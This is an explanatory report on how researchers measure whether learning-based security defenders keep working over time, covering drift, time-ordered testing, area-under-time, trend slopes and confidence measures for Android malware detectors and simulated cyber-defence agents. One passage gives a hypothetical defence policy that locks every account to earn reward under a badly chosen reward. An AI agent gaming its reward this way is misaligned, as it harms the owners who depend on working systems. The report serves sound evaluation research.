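# Measuring whether learning-based security systems keep working: stability, compliance and slow degradation

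## What does a detection score leave out?

A learning-based security system is a program that protects computers or networks and learns its behaviour from data or trial and error, instead of following rules written by an expert. Common examples are spam filters, malware scanners and monitors that watch network traffic for break-ins. Researchers and vendors usually judge such a system with a single test. They run it on a mix of attacks and harmless activity, and publish how often it was right as one number. The system may then stay in service for years, while software changes, attackers change their methods, and the owner retrains it, perhaps dozens of times. The test doesn't measure how well the system holds up through these changes, so that has to be measured separately.

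### Detectors and responders

In this report, a *defender* is any learning-based security system. A *detector* is a defender that labels files, messages or network traffic as malicious or benign. A *responder* is a defender that chooses an action, such as isolating an infected machine or restoring it from a clean copy.

Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, is a standard research example. It inspects an app without running it and records yes-or-no facts, such as whether the app requests a particular permission or calls a particular system function. From labelled apps, it learns a weight for each fact so that the weighted sum separates malicious apps from benign ones. It then computes this sum for each new app and raises an alarm if the result falls on the malicious side of a threshold. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt Drebin for a collection of 259,230 apps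 from 2014 to 2018, and the list of possible facts had more than two million entries.

Drebin is a classifier, so it learns from both malicious and benign examples. An anomaly detector learns only what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Learning (In) Security* that classifiers do reasonably well on attacks that resemble known ones but hardly ever catch new ones, while anomaly detectors catch more new attacks but give alarms that are hard to explain. Both need retraining on recent samples, either from scratch or by adjusting the existing model. For a classifier, experts also have to label the new samples, which takes enough time that owners cannot simply retrain every day.

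KEEP is one of two learned responders that *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) treats as the reference points of its field. It learned by repeatedly defending a simulated network, receiving points for the outcome, and adjusting its choices towards those that earned more, without a list of correct answers. To retrain it, an owner repeats that process, ideally in a simulator that matches the current network.

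### Counting right and wrong alarms

A detector's verdict on an event can turn out in four ways, and the table that counts them is the confusion matrix. A true positive is an attack that raised an alarm, and a false negative is an attack that did not. A false positive is a harmless event that raised an alarm, and a true negative is a harmless event that passed quietly. The common scores are ratios of these counts:

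- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of attacks caught: TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: TP / (TP + FP).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm: FP / (FP + TN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high.

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 99 of the attacks but also raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

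| | Attack | Harmless event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

The staff receive about 10,000 false alarms along with 99 true ones. Precision is 99 / 10,098, a little under 1%, and F1 is about 0.02. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is still 99%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%.

The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of events that are attacks. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) brought the argument to computer security with the medical example of a 99% accurate test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson also considered a small computer site with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. He calculated that even a detector with perfect recall would need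 a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected that at much higher false-positive rates, the person on duty would learn to ignore the alarms.

The proportion of attacks in the test set therefore has a large effect on precision and F1. On a test set that is half attacks, the detector in the table would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.99. On the live network, with the same recall and false-positive rate, its F1 is 0.02. Small changes after deployment can also add a lot of work for staff, who get another 2,000 false alarms a day if the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%.

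### Drift, evasion and poisoning

The rates often change without anyone intending it, because of *concept drift*, a change over time in the data a detector receives or in how that data relates to the correct label. A new version of Android brings new system functions, and a permission that once distinguished malware may become common in ordinary apps. Attackers add to the drift by constantly producing new variants. Ceschin and colleagues cite a figure from Google that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

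In *evasion*, an attacker deliberately disguises an attack at detection time so that the trained model mislabels it, but the model doesn't change. In *poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the data the defender learns from, and the damage stays in the model until somebody removes it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes attacks at deployment from attacks at training. It traces the earliest poisoning work to computer security, first against programs that generated signatures for computer worms (2006) and then against spam filters (2008).

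A detector that is never retrained becomes less accurate as the data drifts. Frequent retraining keeps it current, but each round of new data also gives an attacker a chance to poison the detector.

### Learning to act

A reader needs four terms to follow experiments on responders such as KEEP, which learn by reinforcement learning. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the responder observes into an action. The *reward* is the number the responder receives after each step. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values of −2 when the attacker compromises a machine, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for taking no action. An *episode* is one complete run of the simulation, which ends after a fixed number of steps or when some other condition is met. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward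 per episode as possible. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the neural network's initial weights or the actions the responder tries. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different policies.

Training takes place in a simulator because the method learns from mistakes, which no one wants on a working network. The simulator discussed most often below is *CAGE Challenge 4*, which TTCP, a five-nation defence research partnership, released as a public competition in February 2024. The organisers, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, designed it to test whether several learning agents can defend an enterprise network together, as they describe in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

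The simulated network covers a military base, its headquarters and a contractor. Of the five defending agents, two protect each of the base's two deployed networks, one per security zone, and the fifth protects headquarters. The contractor's network has no defender, so the attacker always keeps a foothold there. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and these numbers change at random. Simulated users work at every machine. They sometimes set off false alerts and occasionally let the attacker in by opening a phishing email. The attacker is scripted and chooses each move using a fixed table of probabilities, based on how far its attack on the target machine has progressed.

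An episode lasts 500 steps, and the official score is the average total reward over 100 episodes. The defenders start at zero and can only lose points, so a perfect score is zero. When a user cannot work, they lose one point in most places and ten in a zone that is critical to the current mission. They lose between one and ten points for each act of sabotage by the attacker. Their own actions can also lose points, because restoring a machine takes five steps, during which its user cannot work. A sample run with placeholder agents on the challenge site of TTCP (2024) averaged about −18,386. Rice and colleagues measured KEEP at about −191 and the other reference responder, H-MARL Expert, at about −131. Learning did not guarantee a win. The system in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) was the best entry in the competition that did not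 rely on hand-written heuristics, and it came fifth.

Average reward has the same weakness as F1 in being only one number. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found that earlier work judged learned responders only by mean reward per episode and its variance. They also note that simulators usually calculate reward at the end of a step, so if the attacker takes a machine and the responder recovers it within the same step, the score doesn't reflect the compromise.

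### Stability, compliance and slow degradation

A defender can do well on these scores and still lack stability, fail to comply with operating limits, or give way to slow degradation.

Stability has two senses, and writers often use the word without saying which they mean. *Stability over calendar time* is how well a trained defender keeps its performance as the world changes, with the model left as it is. Every training run can produce almost the same detector, and that detector can still be out of date within months. *Stability over training* is how steadily performance climbs during training, and how close runs with different seeds end up in performance, while the world (in practice, the simulator) stays the same. Even in a simulator that never changes, a responder can turn out well on one seed and badly on the next.

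Android malware detectors show why tests should account for when apps appeared. Published F1 scores in malware detection reach 0.99 and above, but Kan and colleagues found that the performance of well-known Android detectors can drop by up to 50% in realistic tests. Among other things, a realistic test doesn't allow a detector to train on apps newer than the ones it classifies.

KEEP shows how much scores can vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in its released training program and trained new policies from scratch on three seeds, which scored between about −317 and −190. They reproduced the published score of −194, but it describes one policy, and someone who followed the same training procedure could easily get one that loses over 100 points more per episode. With only three seeds, the true spread may be wider. Most papers in the field give readers no way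 to judge such variation. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security and judged that 44 of them paid too little attention to it.

Retraining involves both senses of stability. It is the usual remedy for decline over calendar time, but a responder's performance can also change because results vary from one training run to the next.

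*Compliance* means that the defender stays within the operating limits its owner has set, such as a cap on downtime. McFadden and colleagues give the extreme example of a policy that locks every account on the network, which is worthless but can earn a high reward if the designer chose the reward badly. CAGE Challenge 4 deducts points when users cannot work. But it adds those penalties to the ones for damage done by the attacker, and in a mission-critical zone one failed piece of work and one act of sabotage each lose ten points, so the total does not show which occurred. The simulator also deducts one point for every restore command, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. Rice and colleagues attribute 41.4% of KEEP's loss to this penalty, which amounts to nearly 80 restore commands per episode. A bank and a research laboratory might disagree about whether 80 is acceptable,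 and neither could decide from a score of −191 alone.

*Resistance to slow degradation* is the ability to withstand many small losses, accidental or deliberate, that would add up to a large one without setting off any check. Axelsson noted in 2000 that an attacker may teach an anomaly detector to treat an attack as normal, since the detector learns what is normal from the activity it watches. This could happen after the detector has passed its acceptance test with an excellent score. Later tests may not help much if each compares the detector only with its state the week before. Suppose recall starts at 99% and falls by 0.2 percentage points a week. After a year it is below 89%, but each weekly drop is too small to notice, since it amounts to a fifth of one attack in a test of 100.

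How pressing this is depends on the kind of defender, because learned detectors are in everyday use while learned responders remain at the research stage. Gmail's phishing filter is a learned detector, and Ceschin and colleagues cite a survey figure of at least 53% of organisations using AI somewhere in their security. Rice and colleagues, by contrast, know of no responder in production whose policy came from reinforcement learning. Companies do automate their responses, but with playbooks, which are fixed instructions that run when a known sign of attack appears. When DST Group, Australia's defence science agency, announced CAGE Challenge 4, it wrote that autonomous cyber operations needed further research to become an operational capability. These limits apply to policies learned by trial and error, not to every product that uses AI. In July 2026 the security company Blackpoint Cyber put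 on general sale an AI agent that contains attacks on user accounts by itself, as reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

Researchers can test a detector on real apps or emails from successive years and see how its scores change. Almost all the evidence on learned responders comes from simulators and small testbeds, so there is a good deal of data on how they vary between training runs, but almost none on how their performance changes after deployment.

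## How is a detector's decline over time measured?

To measure decline, researchers train a detector on samples from before a certain date, leave it unchanged, and score it separately on samples from each later month. Much malware research has instead used a test that cannot show this decline.

### Learning from the future

In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the samples, divides them into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until every part has been the test part. This works well when the data stays the same over time, but malware changes. It also comes in families, which are groups of closely related programs. After a shuffle, the training parts are likely to contain a few members of every family in the test part, including families that appeared only at the end of the period. A detector used in 2014 could not have learned from a family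 that appeared in 2018.

Kan and colleagues call this error *temporal bias*. They speak of *spatial bias* when the share of malware in an experiment is unrealistic. To remove both, they set three constraints:

- **C1.** Every training sample is older than every test sample.
- **C2.** Within each test period, the malicious and benign samples come from the same stretch of time. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by which Android functions they call.
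- **C3.** The share of malware in the test is close to the share in the wild.

For Android, C3 sets the share of malware in the test set at 10%, a rough average of estimates that ranged from 6% to 16%. This matters because a larger share of malware in the test set raises precision and F1 even if the detector is no better. C3 doesn't apply to training data, so an owner can train on any mix that works.

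Kan and colleagues then measured how much the two biases had affected the results. Of their 259,230 apps, 26,387 were malicious. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners on one file. An app counted as malware if at least four scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three scanners. They trained Drebin and DeepDrebin on the apps from 2014 and tested them on those from 2015 to 2018. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same information about each app as Drebin.

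| Test | Malware in training and test | Drebin F1 | DeepDrebin F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 90% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Train on 2014, test on later years | 90% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Train on 2014, test on later years | 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

At a realistic share of malware, putting the samples in time order lowered Drebin's score by 0.38 and DeepDrebin's by 0.48. With 90% malware, most of that loss did not show. Breaking C2, by taking the malicious and benign apps from different years, had a less predictable effect. The detectors then scored 0.30 and 0.37, so a badly designed test can also make a detector look worse than it is.

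These numbers are now dated. The 2019 conference paper that Kan and colleagues extended used only 129,728 apps, from 2014 to 2016. Drebin's score fell from 0.91 to 0.58, and that of MaMaDroid, a detector that models which system functions call which, from 0.83 to 0.32. But *DRMD* (2025), which trains a malware detector by reinforcement learning, still gives all three constraints as conditions for a valid test.

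### Area under time

A test over 48 months produces 48 scores, which are awkward to compare between detectors. Kan and colleagues condense them into the *area under time*, or AUT, the average height of the performance curve. For a metric P measured in N successive periods,

AUT = [(P₁ + P₂)/2 + (P₂ + P₃)/2 + … + (Pₙ₋₁ + Pₙ)/2] / (N − 1), where n = N.

Each term is the average of two neighbouring periods, so the formula treats the curve as a row of trapezoids. The first and last periods therefore count half as much as the others. The result lies between 0 and 1.

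Suppose detector A has an F1 of 0.70 in each of five months, while detector B's monthly F1 is 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Both have an AUT of 0.70, because A's terms are all 0.70 and B's terms (0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55) average 0.70. Despite the equal AUTs, an owner who plans to replace the detector after two months should prefer B, and one who plans to keep it for a year should probably prefer A. The AUT would also be 0.70 if B's scores came in the opposite order and the detector were improving.

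Over the 48 test months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49. Drebin's yearly AUT was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, so nearly all of its decline came in the first two years.

Kan and colleagues found much less decline outside Android. They trained a detector of malicious Windows programs on three months of EMBER, a public dataset, and tested it on the following 21 months, where its AUT was 0.80. F1 fell after January 2018 and then levelled off. Some of that fall may be due to the dataset rather than to changes in malware, because EMBER's creators deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 part. For PDF files the AUT was 0.97, but the test covered only ten weeks in 2012. Kan and colleagues suggest that the structure of malicious PDFs may be easier to recognise, or that ten weeks is too short for drift to appear, but they can't tell which from their data.

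AUT is still used. A malware-detection benchmark described in *DeepTrust* (2025) ranks entries by AUT over four test rounds from 2020 to 2022. That track sets no limit on false positives, although a large number of them does lower F1.

### The Theil–Sen slope

AUT measures the level of performance, so we need a second number to measure its direction. The *Theil–Sen slope* is the median change per month across all pairs of periods. Five months make ten pairs. For detector A, all ten changes are zero, so the slope is 0. For detector B, the F1 falls by 10 percentage points between neighbouring months, by 20 points over two months, and so on. Every pair therefore shows a fall of 10 points a month, and the slope is −10.

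The median makes the slope resistant to outliers. Suppose B's F1 in the third month had been 0.10. Four of the ten pairs include that month, and their slopes would range from −70 to +50. The other six would still have slopes of −10, so the median would stay at −10.

| Monthly F1 | AUT | Theil–Sen slope (points a month) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.70 | −10 |
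| 0.90, 0.80, 0.10, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.55 | −10 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

This resistance is useful for estimating a trend, but it also means the slope doesn't show the month in which the third detector almost stopped working, which its owner would want to know about. The slope also can't distinguish a detector that is steadily good from one that is steadily useless, as the first and last rows show. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) reports this problem with Infer, a program that checks source code for flaws. For one release of Infer, the yearly F1 had a slope of exactly zero in 178 of 202 software projects. In 176 of those, F1 was zero every year.

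Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, use the slope in a benchmark named AURORA. They tested ten Android detectors on data from the 30 months up to December 2024. All ten lost between 0.81 and 1.61 points of F1 a month, even though each received 400 newly labelled apps every month. On three older datasets, some of the same detectors held steady or improved. A slope therefore describes how a detector performs on a particular stream of data and is not a property of the detector alone.

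Detectors facing the same threats also decline at very different speeds. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested tools that look for malicious packages in npm, the public library of JavaScript code. One tool's detection rate fell from 87% in 2021 to 39% in 2023, while another stayed above 97% throughout. Detection rates don't count false alarms, so the steadier tool is not necessarily better.

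A slope measured over few periods may be only noise. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) tracked a new detector's recall for nine months and found an AUT of 0.93 and a slope of −0.26 points a month. A statistical test for a trend gave a p-value of 0.75, so the data are compatible with no decline. The detector also raises a newer difficulty with C1 because it relies on pretrained models, and the nine test months fall within the period covered by their training data. Even if all the detector's own training samples are older than the test, the pretrained models may have learned something about the later malware.

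### Choices that change the result

How well a detector appears to hold up depends on how long the test runs and when it ends. The 2019 paper found deep learning more robust than the older methods. Over the first 24 months of the extended test, DeepDrebin was still slightly ahead, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.61. After 48 months the lead was gone, and Kan and colleagues withdrew the general claim. Drebin's AUT was 0.55 in months 43 to 45 and 0.14 in the last three, so a test that stopped one quarter earlier would have ended on what looked like a recovery. *TIF* (2025), which trains detectors to rely on features that stay informative, found that AUT fell for every method as test years were added. Its own advantage, up to 8% in the first year, also shrank, though the first-year result is the most relevant one for an owner who retrains annually.

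A detector's AUT can depend heavily on which years are used for training and testing. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on one year of the 2014–2018 apps and tested them on the next, then repeated this for each later pair of years. Drebin's AUT was 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. For MalScan, which analyses the network of function calls inside an app, it was 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. Someone who tested only on 2018 would have picked MalScan, even though it scored 0.10 to 0.33 lower than Drebin in the other three years. Chow and colleagues call this *temporal luck*. They propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over all the splits, which they call A-AUT. This gives 0.72 ± 0.06 for Drebin and 0.56 ± 0.16 for MalScan. A-AUT is the most useful revision of AUT so far, since it requires only a few more training runs. Of the 42 Android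 datasets in their survey, only seven had been tested on more than one time split.

Short time periods show sudden changes but hold fewer samples. The 2014–2018 collection has only 75 apps for December 2016. If about 10% of those are malware, one more missed app lowers that month's recall by more than ten points. AUT gives such a month the same weight as any other, so *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) weights each period by its number of samples. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) compared two-month and two-week windows for predicting a loss of accuracy from changes in the data. The average correlation was around 0.2 for the best measures with two-month windows and at most 0.11 with two-week ones. The paper concludes that drift builds up gradually, but noise in the smaller samples could produce the same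 result.

A time-ordered test requires the date each app appeared. Kan and colleagues used the date an app's code file was last changed, and checked for about 25,000 apps that it matched the app's first appearance on VirusTotal. Chow and colleagues object that attackers can easily alter this date and that Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Old malware also resurfaces years later, and a creation date records when it was made rather than when it reappeared. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app was published in an app market.

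Antivirus scanners sometimes change their verdicts, and Kan and colleagues cite evidence that verdicts on VirusTotal settle after about a year. Scores for the most recent months therefore rest on labels that may still change. The number of scanners that must flag an app before it counts as malware can also affect the scores. Chow and colleagues rebuilt a dataset that had used a threshold of 15 scanners. When they lowered the threshold to two, which adds malware that is harder to recognise, the AUT of a recent detector named HCC fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and over the last 18 months from 0.84 to 0.68. The same change made little difference on the 259,230-app collection.

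The dataset with the 15-scanner rule took its benign apps from Google Play and most of its malware from VirusShare, an online malware archive. To test the effect of such a mixture, Chow and colleagues built training and test sets in which the malicious and benign apps came from different markets. Drebin scored 0.90, but only 0.08 when they swapped the markets in the test set, so it had mostly learned to recognise which market an app came from.

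Chow and colleagues then assembled a new dataset, Hypercube, of 196,450 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2023. Apps were labelled malware if at least two scanners flagged them, and malware makes up 10% of the dataset. Drebin's A-AUT is 0.43 on Hypercube and HCC's is 0.46, compared with 0.72 for both on the older apps. This gap doesn't measure drift alone, because the new labels are also more inclusive than those in the older collection, which required four scanners to agree. The 10% malware rate is also open to doubt, because it is based on estimates from 2019, and when Chow and colleagues drew a random sample from Google Play, under 1% of it was malware.

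**The decision threshold.** If researchers choose a new alarm threshold for each test month, they use labels that the detector's owner wouldn't have yet. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a Windows malware detector on three months of data and fixed the threshold there, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The actual rate was 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another. On a million harmless files, that would be 3,500 or 6,200 false alarms instead of 1,000. The ROC-AUC, the probability that a malicious file scores higher than a harmless one, never fell below 0.9986, so the detector still ranked files almost perfectly even though the fixed threshold no longer gave the intended false-positive rate.

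A change of data source can have a stronger effect. The detector in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* ranked malware from a new collection well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.95, but missed about half of it at its old thresholds. Some researchers avoid the problem by computing AUT on a measure that needs no threshold, as *SEED* (2026) does with the area under the precision–recall curve. This is reasonable for comparing learning methods, but it leaves out threshold failures that a detector's owner would easily notice in daily work.

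### Slowing the decline, and the cost

If an owner retrains the detector during the test, AUT measures the detector and the retraining schedule together. Kan and colleagues used AUT in this way to compare three remedies over the 48 months. *Incremental retraining* adds every new app, with its correct label, to the training data each month. *Active learning* does the same with only the apps the detector is least certain about. *Rejection* leaves the model unchanged but quarantines uncertain apps for a person to check instead of classifying them.

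| Remedy | Apps to label | Apps in quarantine | Drebin AUT | DeepDrebin AUT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Active learning, 1% a month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Active learning, 10% a month | 20,127 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Active learning, 25% a month | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Incremental retraining | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Rejection | 0 | 29,391 (Drebin), 35,127 (DeepDrebin) | 0.54 | 0.61 |

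Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day by hand. At that rate, incremental retraining would take about 52 working days of labelling every month, which is not feasible without automatic labels. Active learning at 1% would take half a day a month and achieve nearly half of the possible gain. Further gains need many more labels. Going from 10% to 25% adds more than 30,000 labels for an improvement of 0.04 to 0.06.

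*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) helps explain why a few labels make such a difference. It traces decline to features whose link with malware or with benign apps no longer holds. A good update raises the share of features that still indicate the correct class, and this may not take many examples.

Even the figures for full retraining probably overstate performance, because they are based on the assumption that the right label arrives within the month, and antivirus verdicts can take a year to settle. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, monthly retraining kept the false-positive rate between 0.03% and 0.19% in most months, but the rate still reached 0.34% one January, more than three times the target.

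Kan and colleagues also tried changing the share of malware in the training data, which requires no new labels. Raising it from 10% to 55% increased Drebin's AUT only from 0.50 to 0.51. The number of malicious apps it missed fell from 13,251 to 10,409, but false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053, which means more work for whoever reviews them. The change was more useful when combined with rejection. Compared with rejection alone, it cut Drebin's quarantine from 29,391 apps to 10,891 and raised its AUT slightly, to 0.56.

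Both active learning and rejection select apps based on the detector's uncertainty. If the detector is confident but wrong about a new kind of malware, active learning won't select the app for labeling and rejection won't quarantine it.

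## Can a detector's confidence fail while its accuracy holds?

Most detectors produce a score along with each verdict, and owners treat that score as a measure of confidence, the opposite of uncertainty. Drebin's confidence is the distance between an app's weighted sum and the alarm threshold. A neural network such as DeepDrebin computes a probability for each of the two classes, and its confidence is the higher probability, called the *softmax confidence*.

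Confidence helps determine which cases people look at. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system in which language models investigate security alerts. A verdict of "false positive" closes the alert, possibly with no further human review. The model that makes the final decision must give a confidence value with it, and is instructed to use values of 0.8 and above only for verdicts that the evidence directly supports.

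Active learning also depends on confidence, because confidence determines which cases experts label. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) simulated analysts who labelled 200 apps a month. The best earlier method still missed 14% of malware, while their own detector, HCC, missed 9%. HCC's uncertainty score had selected apps from the malware family that caused the most misses, and the earlier method's had not. The paper also shows how confident mistakes can arise. An older type of network placed half the apps from a family it had never seen in or near the region of benign apps, where a detector's uncertainty tends to be low.

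### Risk, coverage and the excess area

A detector that can decline to give a verdict is a *selective classifier*. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) describes the usual way to evaluate one. The method ranks predictions by confidence and accepts only the most confident. The share accepted is the *coverage*, and the share of errors among the accepted predictions is the *selective risk*. The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. The paper's image classifier was wrong on 29% of all test images, but on about 6% of the half it was most confident about.

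The area under this curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages. For n predictions,

AURC = (1/n) × Σ (errors among the j most confident predictions) / j, summed over j = 1, …, n.

Even a perfect ranking has some area under its curve, because full coverage means accepting the errors too. The *excess area*, E-AURC, is the ranking's area minus that of the best possible ranking of the same predictions, so zero is ideal. With one error in five predictions, accuracy is 80% wherever the error ranks, but the area is 0.04 if the error is the least confident prediction and about 0.46 if it is the most confident.

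| Confidence rank of the error | Risk at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% coverage | AURC | E-AURC | Failure AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (least confident) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 (most confident) | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0 |

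The last column shows the *failure AUROC*, the probability that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one. When the error ranks third in confidence, two of the four correct predictions are more confident and two are less confident, so the failure AUROC is 0.5, the value expected by chance.

Moving the error up one place always lowers failure AUROC by 0.25. The same move affects E-AURC much more near the top, because a confident error stays among the accepted predictions however many others the owner rejects. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider this weighting excessive and propose dividing the accepted errors by all cases instead of by accepted cases. In the example, each step up would then add the same 0.04.

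E-AURC also depends on the detector's error rate, e. If confidence is pure noise, the selective risk equals e at every coverage, and the excess area is about −(1 − e) × ln(1 − e). That is 0.02 for a detector with 2% errors and 0.095 for one with 10%, though neither detector's confidence contains any information. Failure AUROC would be 0.5 for both, but it doesn't show whether a detector makes ten errors a month or a thousand, so it makes sense to report E-AURC and failure AUROC together, along with F1.

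None of these measures tests *calibration*. A detector is calibrated if, for example, the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose a detector is right on 92% of apps and reports 92% confidence for every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst can't use its confidence to choose which apps to check. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that the usual repairs for calibration do little for selection, because they rescale the confidences and rarely change their order. The paper also treats a shift in the data as a separate source of error that better calibration doesn't remove.

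An accurate classifier's confidence scores can be very bad at separating its errors from its correct predictions. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) describes a leading image classifier that accepted only images whose confidence passed a threshold, yet was wrong on at least 5% of them however few it accepted. Cattelan and Silva repaired it without retraining by centring the network's raw outputs for each image and dividing them by their overall size. The classifier could then reach a 2% error rate while accepting 55% of images. This repair can't help a detector whose only outputs are "malicious" and "benign", because the rescaling would give every app the same confidence.

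### From ranking to workload

Ranking cases well by uncertainty is not enough in daily work, because the owner has to set a threshold before the month's cases arrive. The *referral rate* is the share of cases whose uncertainty exceeds that threshold and which therefore go to an analyst.

Suppose analysts can check 400 apps a month. The detector's owner can set a referral threshold without labels by sorting the uncertainty scores from the past six months and choosing the 2,400th highest, which would have produced an average of 400 referrals a month. If 3,000 apps arrive next month and 600 exceed the threshold, the referral rate is 20%, but the analysts can check only 13.3%. They receive 200 apps too many, even if the uncertainty scores rank the detector's errors perfectly.

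AURORA, a benchmark by Herzog and colleagues, simulates this routine. Its October 2026 version uses an extended edition of Hypercube, the Google Play dataset that Chow and colleagues assembled. The detectors trained on 67,953 apps from 2021 and then classified 157,012 apps from the next three years. After each month, they received correct labels for 400 apps, which most detectors selected based on their own uncertainty. The first half of 2022 served only to set the initial threshold. The results are averages over five seeds and cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

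The ten detectors include Drebin, DeepDrebin, HCC, DRMD and TIF. The other five are:

- CADE, which measures how far an app lies from groups of known apps
- RAMDA, which also raises an alarm for apps it cannot reconstruct from a compressed description
- SecSVM, a version of Drebin with a cap on every weight
- MalCertain, which uses several uncertainty estimates to correct its verdicts
- a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

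Herzog and colleagues scored HCC and CADE with two confidence measures each, softmax confidence and a measure based on distances between apps. HCC's distance-based measure is the *pseudo-loss* that Chen and colleagues had proposed.

They also tested Transcendent, a *conformal* method, in four configurations by adding two variants of it to both Drebin and DeepDrebin. Transcendent holds back some labelled apps and computes the share of those in the predicted class that look at least as unusual as the new app. A low share means low confidence. One variant holds back one fifth of the labelled apps, and the other holds back each fifth in turn. In total, there were 16 combinations of detector and confidence measure.

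| Detector and confidence measure | F1 (%) | E-AURC (×100) | Failure AUROC, first and last six months | Change in F1 from abstaining (points) | Referral rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRMD | 43.5 | 5.41 | 0.74 → 0.62 | +0.1 | 10.3 |
| RAMDA | 41.5 | 6.15 | 0.62 → 0.62 | −7.3 | 11.2 |
| HCC, softmax | 39.1 | 5.36 | 0.64 → 0.65 | −13.3 | 10.2 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1 | 7.12 | 0.62 → 0.48 | +4.1 | 16.2 |
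| DeepDrebin | 38.5 | 4.53 | 0.72 → 0.65 | −7.4 | 9.9 |
| DeepDrebin, Transcendent (five parts) | 38.4 | 4.70 | 0.71 → 0.61 | +7.0 | 11.4 |
| CADE, softmax | 38.3 | 7.04 | 0.54 → 0.59 | −35.5 | 23.6 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3 | 8.20 | 0.56 → 0.51 | +4.2 | 12.7 |
| TIF | 38.3 | 5.68 | 0.62 → 0.63 | −18.1 | 8.9 |
| Random forest | 37.8 | 4.99 | 0.72 → 0.64 | −13.0 | 10.9 |
| DeepDrebin, Transcendent (one part) | 37.7 | 4.87 | 0.71 → 0.59 | +6.4 | 11.2 |
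| Drebin, Transcendent (five parts) | 32.2 | 5.17 | 0.66 → 0.63 | +6.1 | 9.9 |
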